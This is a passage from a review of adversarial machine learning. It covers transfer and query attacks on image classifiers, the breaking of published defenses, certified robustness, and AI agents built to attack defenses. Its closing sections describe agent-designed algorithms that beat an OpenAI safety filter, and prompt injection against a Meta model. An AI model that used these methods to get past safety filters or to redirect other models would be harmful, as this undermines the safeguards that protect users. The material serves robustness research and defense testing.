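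Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested transfer on a larger problem than digit recognition, using five ImageNet networks and 100 photos that all five classified correctly. When the attacker would accept any wrong label, images made to fool one network also fooled another between 61% and 95% of the time. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong label, the second network gave that label at most 4% of the time.

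They reasoned that an image that fools several models probably exploits something the models have in common, and will therefore fool one more. So they attacked an ensemble, by looking for a change δ that minimizes

−log( Σᵢ αᵢ pᵢ(l | x + δ) )

where pᵢ is the probability that model i gives to the target label l, and the weights αᵢ sum to 1. They built the attack on four networks and tested it on the fifth. The fifth network now gave the chosen label between 11% and 46% of the time. Three of the five networks were versions of one design, ResNet, and the attack did best when one of those was the target, which may be because the ensemble then included two close relatives.

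Liu and colleagues also sent images to Clarifai, a commercial service whose model, training data and list of labels they did not know. They had used the ensemble to alter each image so that it would receive a chosen label. Clarifai gave 76% of these images labels unrelated to what the images showed, and 18% received labels that the researchers judged by eye to be close to the chosen one. For images made with a single network, the figures were 57% and 2%. Clarifai labelled one picture of a pug, altered to be classified as a sea lion, "sea seal" and "ocean".

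These attacks changed the images a lot. The targeted ensemble attack changed pixels by about 30 (root mean square) on a scale from 0 to 255. Most later work allowed no pixel to change by more than 16, so Liu and colleagues' success rates don't apply at the usual limits.

Under a fixed budget, researchers ran into an awkward trade-off. Taking many small steps almost always fools the surrogate but transfers worse than taking a single large one. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, explained this as overfitting, by analogy with a model that memorizes its training data. The small steps lead to a peak of the surrogate's loss that other models don't share. Their remedy was momentum, a standard technique in which each step also depends on the earlier gradients:

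gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α sign(gₜ₊₁)

The division puts all gradients on the same scale, and μ controls how much of the earlier gradients to keep. Suppose μ is 1 and a pixel's scaled gradients in three successive steps are 3, 2 and −1. The ordinary attack moves the pixel up, up and down. With momentum, the running totals are 3, 5 and 4, so the pixel moves up all three times. A brief reversal, which might be specific to the surrogate, doesn't change the direction.

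Training on varied images is a common way to reduce overfitting, and Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) applied the same idea to attacks in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*. At each step, with a probability of one half, they randomly resized the image and padded its edges before computing the gradient. An alteration that still works after these changes can't depend on exact pixel positions. The table gives their success rates for attacks computed on one network, Inception v3, with a budget of 15 out of 255.

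| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One step | 64.6% | 23.5% | 21.7% | 8.0% |
| Many steps | 99.9% | 14.8% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| Many steps, random resizing | 99.9% | 35.5% | 21.4% | 5.5% |
| Many steps, momentum | 99.9% | 36.6% | 27.5% | 8.9% |
| Many steps, both | 99.9% | 63.9% | 47.9% | 14.3% |

The two techniques work well together, but even the best attack fooled the network in the last column only one time in seven. That network had been trained on adversarial examples made with several other models, a method called ensemble adversarial training.

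### The NIPS 2017 competition

Google Brain organized a public competition for transfer attacks, and defenses against them, at the 2017 NIPS conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) explains that researchers who test their own defenses can't anticipate every attack, so the organizers wanted independent teams on each side, all trying to win.

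The competition had three tracks, for attacks that cause any wrong label, attacks that cause a chosen label, and defenses. Teams submitted programs, and the organizers ran every attack against every defense on 5,000 secret ImageNet-like images. For each batch of 100 images, they randomly chose an L∞ budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255 and gave each program 500 seconds. An attack got a point whenever it fooled a defense on an image, and a defense got a point for each correct label. The final score was the average over all opponents and images.

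An attacking program could not inspect or query the defenses. It scored well only if its images fooled many unknown models, so the rules directly rewarded transfer.

The final round had 91 entries in the first track, 65 in the second and 107 in the third. A team from Tsinghua University that included Dong won all three. Its attack for causing any wrong label used momentum against an ensemble of eight public models, four of them adversarially trained. It succeeded 78.2% of the time, compared with 34.6% for the best of the organizers' sample attacks, the one-step method. For chosen labels, the team had seen no transfer in its own tests, so it attacked several commonly used models directly instead of relying on transfer. That attack succeeded 40.2% of the time. The organizers had picked a task for which good public classifiers existed, and the score probably reflects how many defenders had built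 on them.

The winning defense was a network that removed the attacker's noise before classification. It labeled 95.3% of the attacked images correctly on average, but only 11.8% of those produced by the most effective attack against it. The defense with the best worst-case result, 53.6%, finished 24th. Kurakin and colleagues computed the worst-case scores after the contest, so these scores did not affect the ranking. A real attacker would use whichever attack works best, so the average overstated how secure the defenses were. Even the worst-case scores came from attacks whose makers had never seen the defenses. Kurakin and colleagues note that defenses of the winning type fail once the attacker knows about them.

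Xie and colleagues, some of whom had placed second in the contest's defense track by randomizing the input, later tested a new attack on the top defenses. They reported an average success rate of 73.0%, 6.6 points higher than that of the contest's winning attack. The largest perturbation the contest allowed, 16 out of 255, is still the usual limit in papers on transfer.

### Attacks that only send queries

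An attacker who can query the target may not need a surrogate. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the kind called a "systematization of knowledge" (SoK), sorts query-based attacks by what the target returns.

Some services return a confidence score for every class. A score-based attack can then estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and observing how the scores change. The simplest way is to nudge each pixel value up and down in turn. A 299 × 299 color image has 268,203 values, so estimating a single gradient this way would take more than half a million queries. Later attacks needed far fewer queries because they changed many pixels at once in random directions or didn't use gradients at all. Square Attack, one of the most efficient of these, uses random search.

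Other services return only a label. A decision-based attack typically starts from an image that already has the wrong label and moves it toward the original photo, keeping a change only if the label stays wrong. Lowd and Meek's 2005 attack on spam filters worked on the same principle. Each label reveals little about the model, so these attacks are slow. In one comparison by Suya and colleagues, the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time with 10,000 queries, while attacks that used all the scores succeeded almost every time.

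Query attacks adapt to the actual target, so they can succeed where transfer fails, but they need new queries for every image. A service can charge for these queries, limit their number or notice the pattern. An attacker who trains a surrogate needs queries only for the training. Papernot and colleagues sent 800 queries to Amazon's classifier and could then alter all 10,000 test digits without sending another. But training a surrogate this way works poorly on complex photos, according to Suya and colleagues, and attackers there mostly rely on public models.

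The two approaches also combine well. Suya and colleagues attacked four surrogates, then ran Square Attack only on the images for which transfer failed. This cut the average number of queries from 2,317 to 117, and the attack succeeded on every image in both cases.

### Why attacks transfer

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested in 2014 that models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a change to an input that aligns with one model's weights also aligns with another's. Liu and colleagues tested this by measuring the angle between their ImageNet networks' gradients for the same image. The gradients were almost at right angles, which seems to contradict the explanation.

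They then looked at larger changes. Starting from a photo, they moved in two directions, one along the gradient of a network called VGG-16 and one at random, and recorded each network's label at every point. The regions in which the networks still gave the correct label had very similar outlines, and all ended much sooner along the gradient than in the random direction. VGG-16's region also had a small hole close to the photo, where only VGG-16 gave the wrong label. An attack that stops in such a hole fools only VGG-16, which helps explain why the smallest successful changes rarely transfer.

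Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out when transfer should occur. Let ĝ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss and g the gradient of the target's. An attacker with an L2 budget of ε moves the input by δ = εĝ/‖ĝ‖. If the target's loss is roughly linear over that distance, it rises by

δ·g = ε‖g‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. With full access to the target, cos θ would be 1. So transfer depends on how sensitive the target is to its inputs, which is the size of g, and on how well the two gradients align. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, which is how much the surrogate's loss varies. If it is very uneven, the attack gets stuck on a local peak that belongs to the surrogate alone.

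They tested this on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, using models from logistic regression to neural networks. They also varied regularization, a training penalty that keeps a model simple. All three factors mattered. Simpler models usually made better surrogates because their losses were smoother, and strongly regularized targets were harder to attack. The same held for poisoning attacks.

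The formula also helps explain how attacks can transfer between models whose gradients Liu and colleagues found to be nearly orthogonal. Two random directions in a 224 × 224 color image typically have a cosine of about 0.0026. A cosine of 0.05 would look like zero in a table of results, yet an attack with that alignment to the target's gradient would raise the target's loss about 20 times as much as random noise does. That is still only a twentieth of the effect of an attack with full access, which fits the large perturbations that transfer tends to need.

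None of this explains why separately trained models have aligned gradients. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argued that images contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that do help predict the label. Models trained on similar data learn many of the same patterns, so an attack that alters those patterns misleads all of the models.

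In their main experiment, they altered training images slightly so that a network misclassified each one, then relabeled the images with the network's wrong answers. A picture of a dog might now be labeled "cat". To a person, the new training set looked mislabeled, but a fresh network trained only on this set classified unaltered test images far better than chance. The only consistent link between the images and their new labels was the alteration, so it must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats. In another test, the network designs that learned most from such a set were also most easily fooled by attacks transferred from the network that had produced it. This supports the idea that shared patterns cause transfer, although it doesn't rule out other causes.

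### What evaluations of black-box attacks got wrong

Dong and colleagues reported that the momentum attack transferred from Inception v3 to Inception v4 48.8% of the time, while Xie and colleagues reported 36.6%. Each group chose its own images and settings, so both figures could be right, but a reader comparing numbers across papers could easily mistake a difference in setup for progress.

Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, were early critics of how researchers compared the transferability of attacks. One attack may transfer better than another only because it changes the image more, and on one sample image the size of the changes varied between attacks by a factor of thousands. Some attacks also depend on fractions of a brightness step, which disappear when the attacker saves the image in an ordinary format such as PNG. Petrov and Hospedales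 therefore ran each attack at full strength, cut its changes back to the same series of limits, and rounded the pixels before testing.

Suya and colleagues collected 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers. (Of the 16 AI security surveys that Zhang (2026) examined in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, theirs cites the most attack papers per defense paper, 34.4, though one would expect a survey of attacks to lean that way.) Much of the work on transfer assumed a surrogate trained on the same kind of data as the target. A real attacker is more likely to have plenty of data that is only roughly similar, and Suya and colleagues found no attack designed for that case. They found only one designed for services that return scores for just the top few labels, as many commercial services do. When they adapted Square Attack to use the top score, it outperformed the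 existing method but mostly did worse than an attack that used only the label.

Suya and colleagues also found weak comparisons. One paper reported that its new query attack beat Square Attack, but the new attack could use surrogates and Square Attack could not. A fairer comparison would have been with Suya and colleagues' combination of surrogates and Square Attack, which needed 117 queries on average, while the new attack needed 1,242. The idea behind that combination was older than the paper that introduced the new attack.

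In experiments by Suya and colleagues, the success of transfer attacks depended heavily on how long they ran. Papers usually compare attacks after the same number of steps, often ten, or 40 when the attack aims for a chosen label. One attack that combines momentum with random resizing rose from under 20% success to nearly 80% when it ran longer. It did slightly worse than a rival after the same number of steps, but it was nearly twice as fast and did better after the same amount of time. An attacker can't tell when to stop by watching the surrogate, because the attacks fooled the surrogate almost at once, while success on the target kept rising long afterward.

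The largest comparison so far is *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed more than 100 transfer attacks and tested them under common settings, usually with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16 out of 255. Averaged over 13 models and defenses, the basic iterated attack succeeded 27.7% of the time, momentum 38.3%, random resizing with momentum 49.6%, and the best recent method 91.2%. But several attacks that came out after variance tuning, a refinement of momentum that scored 52.7%, did worse than it, including two at 36.3% and 39.9%. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons. Some authors left out strong earlier methods, and some who transformed the input compared their attack only with methods that didn't.

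Wang and colleagues' averages include ResNet-50 itself, which nearly every attack fools. Without it, the basic attack's average falls to about 22%. Their comparison also fixes the number of steps at ten, which favors methods that compute many gradients in each step. Most of the weaker attacks scored close to 40% against the adversarially trained model, regardless of how they did against other models, which suggests that the model gets many of those images wrong even without an attack.

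*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) proposes stricter rules that deal with part of this. It counts only images that every model in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack. Its main test lowers the budget from 16/255 to 4/255, so that an attack can't succeed just by degrading the image. A second test keeps the larger budget but requires the attack to produce a chosen label. With both the smaller budget and a chosen label, most attacks almost never succeeded.

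Other recent work has found that the usual tests can also underestimate transfer because they rely on ordinary surrogates. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) used 2,000 ImageNet photos to compare surrogates with and without adversarial training. Attacks from the adversarially trained surrogates transferred better overall, and models that resisted attacks from ordinary surrogates were vulnerable to attacks from other robust models. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) treated the choice of surrogate as a move in a game between attacker and defender. Letting the attacker use a defended surrogate multiplied the expected loss of accuracy by 3.73 on CIFAR-10 and by 2.15 on ImageNet.

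Which techniques improve transfer depends on the surrogate. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that random resizing, which researchers had treated as almost always helpful, can make transfer worse when the surrogate is a robust model.

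## Broken defenses and the rules for testing them

By early 2025, researchers had broken more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses against adversarial examples, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Many of these defenses failed in much the same way. Their developers concluded that a model was robust because existing attacks failed against it. Someone else then adapted an attack to the defense, often only slightly, and it succeeded.

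### Defensive distillation and the Carlini-Wagner attack

The best-known early case is defensive distillation. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported that it cut the success rate of an attack on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. The method relies on a setting in the last step of a classifier, called softmax, which turns the network's raw scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the raw score, or logit, for class i, the probability of that class is

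pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. The defender proceeds as follows:

1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training image, for example 80% for a 7 and 20% for a 1.
3. Train a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities, at the same temperature.
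4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defense also stopped the fast gradient sign method. That same month, Carlini and Wagner showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that a few small changes to a standard attack could make a distilled network give 96.4% of MNIST digits a wrong label of the attacker's choice. The attack altered 4.7% of the pixels on average.

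A month later they published a more general attack, which became one of the standard tests for new defenses. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, started from the same problem as Szegedy and colleagues, the search for the smallest change δ that produces a chosen label t. In its L2 version, the attack solves

minimize ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

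where

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for class i, so the difference inside f is how far the target label's logit falls below the highest logit of any other class. With κ = 0, f is positive until the target's logit catches up and zero afterwards, and from then on the attacker only tries to shrink δ. With a larger κ, the target's logit must also lead by κ, which makes the mistake more confident and more likely to transfer to other models.

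The constant c balances the two terms. Carlini and Wagner used binary search to find the smallest value of c that works. To keep every pixel valid, they wrote each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searched over w.

They compared seven versions of f, and the choice mattered a great deal. The usual training loss, which earlier attacks had used, did worst. Its slope was tiny near the original image and about half a million times steeper near the closest adversarial example, so no single value of c suited the whole search.

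The attack succeeded on every image against distilled networks for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Distillation forced it to change the images a little more, with the average L2 change rising from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 increase is large in relative terms, but a change of 0.60 spread over a whole image is still less than three brightness steps per value.

### How gradient masking works

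Papernot and colleagues had noticed that distillation shrank the gradients by a factor of about 10³⁰, and thought this was why it worked. That explanation held only for attacks that used those gradients. During training, the softmax uses a temperature of 100, which divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. They stay that large when the defender sets the temperature back to 1.

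An image with a single pixel illustrates the effect on an attacker. Suppose the pixel has brightness x and the "cat" logit exceeds the "dog" logit by 10(0.5 − x). The classifier labels the image "cat" below 0.5 and "dog" above it. At x = 0.2, "cat" leads by 3 and the probability of "dog" is about 4.7%. The loss for "cat" rises with brightness at a slope of about 0.47, so the attacker knows that brightening the pixel will help, and soon crosses 0.5.

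Multiplying both logits by 100 raises the lead to 300 and lowers the probability of "dog" to about 10⁻¹³⁰. A computer that stores numbers in 32 bits can't represent anything positive below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so it rounds both this probability and the slope of the loss to zero. The fast gradient sign method moves each pixel by the sign of its slope, so a slope of zero leaves the pixel unchanged. The classifier is no harder to fool than before, because it still switches to "dog" at exactly 0.5. The attacker just can't use the slope to tell which way to change the pixels.

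This is gradient masking, and there are several ways around it. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses the logits directly, and the lead of "cat" over "dog" still falls steadily as the pixel brightens. An attacker can also divide the logits by 100 before the softmax, which makes the old L-BFGS attack work again. The same change did not work for the fast gradient sign method, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. Attackers can also target a surrogate with smoother gradients. According to Biggio's keynote, the black-box attack that Papernot and colleagues published in 2016 broke distillation this way, so some of the defense's inventors helped to defeat it.

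### Nine defenses from one conference

Defenders soon began to test against attacks with many steps, including the Carlini-Wagner attack, and a new set of defenses seemed to survive them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined every paper accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness against white-box attackers without a proof. Seven of the nine defenses relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking caused by the defense's design. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the threat model each paper had stated.

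They found three causes, each with its own remedy.

Some defenses include a step that has no useful gradient, such as rounding. If the one-pixel classifier first rounds x to the nearest tenth, a tiny change in x usually has no effect, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. Attackers can get around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. They run the defended model unchanged to get its output, but compute the gradient as though that step were a smooth function that behaves similarly. For rounding, the function can return its input, which recovers the slope of 0.47 at x = 0.2. The directions are slightly wrong, but good enough over many steps of the attack. Using the smooth function for the output too worked far worse, because the attacker was then attacking a different model.

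Other defenses make random changes to the image before classifying it, so the gradient differs each time. Here the attacker averages over many random draws t₁, …, tₙ and follows

(1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ J(θ, tᵢ(x), y)

This is called Expectation over Transformation, or EOT. A later paper points out, according to its abstract in Carlini's *List of Publications*, that randomness also helps attackers who keep trying and makes a defense harder to evaluate. The paper therefore advises designers to avoid randomness where they can.

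The third group of defenses runs the image through a long optimization loop, for example to make it look more like the training data. Gradients computed through such a loop tend to vanish or explode. The attacker can avoid computing them through the loop by writing the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the loop would leave unchanged, and then searching over z.

After these attacks, the six broken defenses had accuracies between 0% and 9%. The seventh, on MNIST, kept 55%. The two defenses without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. One was the method of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% on CIFAR-10. In their own paper, Mądry and colleagues had run tests for all of the warning signs of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues list:

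- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

In each case, an attacker with more freedom or information appears to do no better than one with less, a sign that the stronger attack isn't working properly.

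### The 2019 guidelines

The next year, Carlini and colleagues, a group that included several builders and several breakers of defenses, wrote guidelines for testing them. They described the central difficulty as a negative goal. A defender has to show that no attack works, which no finite set of experiments can do, while an attacker has to find only one that does. They asked researchers to finish a defense and then try as hard as they can to defeat it themselves.

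That attempt has to be an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defense. Running existing attacks at their default settings isn't enough, even if they are the best available, because researchers tuned them against earlier defenses. The guidelines also rule out a "zero-knowledge" attacker, who doesn't know that the defense exists. Carlini and Wagner had used such an attacker in a 2017 paper solely to show that some defenses failed even then, and they later regretted that others cited the paper as a reason to test nothing stronger.

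Carlini and colleagues borrowed Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography. It holds that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except a small secret, such as a key. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily, and the attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. Random numbers generated afresh for each input qualify, but a fixed random vector added to the model's outputs does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected outputs from the actual ones.

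The rules also apply to attackers. If a paper claims that a model is robust to L2 changes of up to 1.5, fooling that model with a small L∞ change may be useful research, but it doesn't refute the claim.

Most of the document is a checklist. It includes trying an attack that doesn't use gradients and one that uses only the model's output labels, adding random noise of the permitted size, removing parts of the defense one at a time, and explaining any important difference from earlier results. It also warns against padding an evaluation with many nearly identical attacks.

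### Thirteen more defenses

Testing did improve. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defense papers with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen defenses from three leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, without knowing in advance which would fail. All thirteen failed, and in most cases the defended model ended up no more robust than an undefended or ordinary baseline. In twelve cases the defense's authors accepted that the attack worked, and in the other nobody replied.

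In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, a blog post about the project, Carlini (2020) says that only three of the thirteen papers made no real attempt at an adaptive attack. The other ten tried and failed to break defenses that Tramèr and colleagues then broke using only known techniques.

Some authors had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defense without adapting it to their own defense. Others had built overly complicated attacks, with extra loss terms that made optimization harder. Tramèr and colleagues kept their attacks as close as possible to plain gradient descent and added complications only when the simple version failed. If a defense had many parts, they looked for the one or two it relied on and attacked those.

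One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the others to zero. A slight change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the predictions shift abruptly and, as its designers intended, the gradient is useless to an attacker. For defenses that are hard to differentiate, Tramèr and colleagues sometimes did better with query-based attacks that others had developed for black-box models, even though they had full access to the models.

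Several defenses try to detect adversarial examples and reject them. If a detector relies on the network's internal responses, an attacker can alter an image until those responses match the ones a real photo of something else produces. The detector then has little evidence that the image was altered.

Carlini wrote that "defenses are failing in just the same way as before", mostly by making gradient descent difficult, although the papers included long arguments that they weren't doing this. According to the joint paper, some authors had also chosen a loss that didn't measure whether an attack succeeded. Better gradients would not have fixed this, because even finding the loss's highest value might not have fooled the model.

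Many papers claimed that adding adversarial training to a new defense increased robustness, but the combination was often less robust than adversarial training alone. This can happen when the attack used in training can't find adversarial examples, so the model never learns to resist them.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each one has to be designed for a particular defense. Carlini added that expert reviewers were scarce and that authors had little to gain from breaking their own defenses.

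### Sabre

Five years after the guidelines came out, IEEE S&P, a top computer-security conference, accepted a defense that failed many of their checks. The defense, Sabre, by Diallo and Patras, is meant to remove an attacker's changes from an input before a network classifies it. Diallo and Patras claimed it was three times as robust as the best existing defense, with attacks succeeding on 11% of CIFAR-10 images instead of 29%.

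Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found results in the Sabre paper that no correct evaluation could produce. Sabre reportedly kept about 93% accuracy when each pixel could change by 0.5, which is enough to turn any image a uniform gray. On a set of speech commands, its reported accuracy was higher under attack (95.7%) than without one (83.6%). Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and screenshots of the paper, and the model identified both problems.

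The cause was a misuse of BPDA. Sabre's processing step already had a useful gradient, but the test code replaced it with a much less useful approximation. Carlini changed one line to remove the approximation, and Sabre's accuracy under attack fell to 0% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST it fell below 5%, and then to 0% with more attack steps.

The developers changed the code three times in response, and Carlini broke each version:

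- The second version rounded the pixels, using a function meant to have a usable gradient. A bug made its slope negative almost everywhere, so the gradient pointed away from adversarial examples. Carlini inserted BPDA, this time where it was needed. Attacks then succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, and on 21% of MNIST digits, compared with 13% for a much older defense that only rounds the pixels to black or white.
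- The third version rounded the inputs to eight levels, which made the gradient zero, and appeared to be 90% accurate under attack. Carlini left out the rounding while computing the attack and put it back for the test, and accuracy fell to 0%.
- The fourth version had no rounding. The standard attack raised its accuracy to 100%, so Carlini put a minus sign in front of the step size. Moving in the opposite direction reduced accuracy to 4%.

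According to Carlini, the developers said at one point that rounding was a necessary part of the original defense, and later said that the original experiments hadn't used it. They also said that by robustness to adaptive attacks they had meant robustness to AutoAttack, a fixed suite of attacks that its makers present as a complement to adaptive attacks.

Sabre is an extreme case, and we can't judge a field by one bad paper. But *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still names poor evaluations as a common reason for slow progress, even on small perturbations.

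### Certified defenses

Certified defenses avoid the cycle by proving that an image's label can't change within the budget. A better attack can't overturn a correct proof. Biggio said in a keynote that a certificate gives a lower bound on robustness, while a failed attack gives only an upper bound.

Exact proofs take too long for large networks. The method that scales best is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned into a practical defense for ImageNet. It takes an ordinary classifier f, adds random noise to many copies of the image and returns the most common answer:

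g(x) = the label c with the highest P( f(x + η) = c ), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here η is Gaussian noise and σ is its standard deviation. If an attacker moves the image slightly, the cloud of noisy copies also moves slightly. Most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so the vote can't change by much. Cohen and colleagues worked out exactly how much. If the winning label has a probability of at least p, with p above one half, then no change with an L2 size below

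R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 84%, R is about 0.5; with p = 99%, it is about 1.16. The proof requires no knowledge of how f works, which is why it applies to networks of any size.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy for L2 changes below 0.5, meaning that the smoothed classifier was right on 49% of images and no change of that size could alter those answers. The budget is small. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 color photo, it allows a change of about a third of a brightness step per value. The usual L∞ budget for ImageNet, 4/255, permits changes with an L2 size of up to about 6, 12 times as large.

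Larger certificates need more noise, which makes the classifier less accurate. They also need more computation, because the defender can only estimate p by sampling. Sampling also means that the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. If the defender accepts a chance of one in a thousand and every noisy copy gets the same label, the largest radius the defender can certify is about 2.5σ with 1,000 copies and about 3.8σ with 100,000, so a hundred times the computation extends the radius by roughly half.

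Smoothing with Gaussian noise certifies robustness only to L2 changes, up to the same size in every direction. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* describes extensions to regions of other shapes, along with a series of negative results about smoothing. These extensions don't address the objection that real attackers may not limit their changes by any norm.

A certificate shows that a classifier's label is stable, but the label can still be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) exploits this by looking for altered images surrounded by a region where the smoothed classifier always gives the same wrong label. It then uses the certificate to prove that the label is constant there.

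### AI agents as attackers

Someone still has to design a new attack for each defense that lacks a proof. In 2023, Carlini tried giving part of that job to a language model in an attack on AI-Guardian, another defense from IEEE S&P. GPT-4 wrote all of the attack code while Carlini supplied the ideas and instructions, according to an abstract in Carlini's *List of Publications*. The attack showed that AI-Guardian was no more robust than an undefended model.

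AutoAdvExBench tests whether an agent can carry out the whole process of breaking a defense. Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 arXiv papers and narrowed them down to 211 varied defenses with public code. They couldn't get most of the code to run within a few hours, usually because it depended on outdated software. They ended up with 51 implementations from 46 papers, and added 24 tidier versions of known defenses that Google had written as exercises for a course. The agent gets the defense's code and 1,000 images, and succeeds if its attack cuts the model's accuracy by more than half.

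The newest scores are in the conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*:

| Agent | Course exercises broken | Researchers' own code broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The exercises barely reveal the difference between the first two models. These models are well over a year old, so the scores probably understate what current agents can do.

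In the first version of the paper, an agent using an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, worked in four stages. It got 31 of the 51 real defenses to run in a suitable form, computed gradients for 22, and carried out a one-step attack on 13 and an iterated attack on 11. It never found a fix when a defense's gradient existed but pointed the wrong way, a problem that human attackers had been solving since 2016. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of the TensorFlow software, because the models kept calling functions missing from that version. Attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense. Carlini and colleagues warn that a successful attack doesn't prove that the original defense fails, since they may have run some defenses with poor settings.

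*Claudini* (2026) has agents invent general attack algorithms for language models instead of attacking one defense after another. An agent reads the code and results of more than 30 existing methods, writes a new one, tests it with a fixed amount of computing power and repeats, largely without human help. The researchers then test the best algorithms on targets the agent hasn't seen.

The best new algorithm succeeded up to 80% of the time against a safety filter from OpenAI, compared with less than 50% for any existing algorithm. The researchers also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads. An algorithm that the agent had developed on smaller, unrelated models succeeded every time against a Meta model trained to resist prompt injection, compared with 82% of the time for the best earlier automated method.

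The researchers propose that every defense should at least withstand this kind of automated search. The first result supports that proposal more strongly, because the agent worked directly against the filter, much as a human would in an adaptive attack. In the second, the agent never saw the defense, so the result shows a stronger general attack, and a defense that withstood it could still fail against an attack designed for that defense.

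Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning parts of published attacks, and new ideas were rare. Access to the earlier methods made a large difference. In one comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the loss it was minimizing to 0.12 when it started with the full collection of methods, but only to 2.12 when it started with a single well-known attack and an internet connection, even though it found and used another published method online.

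## Open-source attack libraries and what they changed

For about a decade, researchers have had attack libraries, which are software packages with working versions of published attacks. These let people test a model without programming each attack from the paper that introduced it. The best-known libraries came out between 2016 and 2018, while the field was growing fast. The evidence supports only weak versions of the claims that they sped up this growth and that they kept so much of the work on small changes to images.

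### How a library runs an attack

Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues (2022), in *Ares*, tested CIFAR-10 classifiers with PGD from IBM's library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). In simplified code, a test with their settings looks like this:

```
model   = wrap(trained_network, pixel_range = 0 to 1)
attack  = PGD(model, norm = L∞, budget = 8/255, step = 2/255, steps = 10)
altered = attack.generate(images, correct_labels)
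score   = share of altered images that the model still labels correctly
```

The first line puts the network in a wrapper, a thin layer of code that gives every model the same commands, whatever software its developer used. The second chooses the attack and its settings. The third runs the attack, using the wrapper to get the gradient at each of the ten steps, and returns the altered images. The last line calculates robust accuracy. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, accuracy fell from 93.07% to 2.25% for an ordinary network and from 82.60% to 51.59% for an adversarially trained one of the same design.

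To try another attack, the user changes only the second line. A black-box attack works without gradients, so the wrapper only has to supply the model's predictions. ART can wrap any function that returns predictions, which lets someone test an online service without seeing the model behind it.

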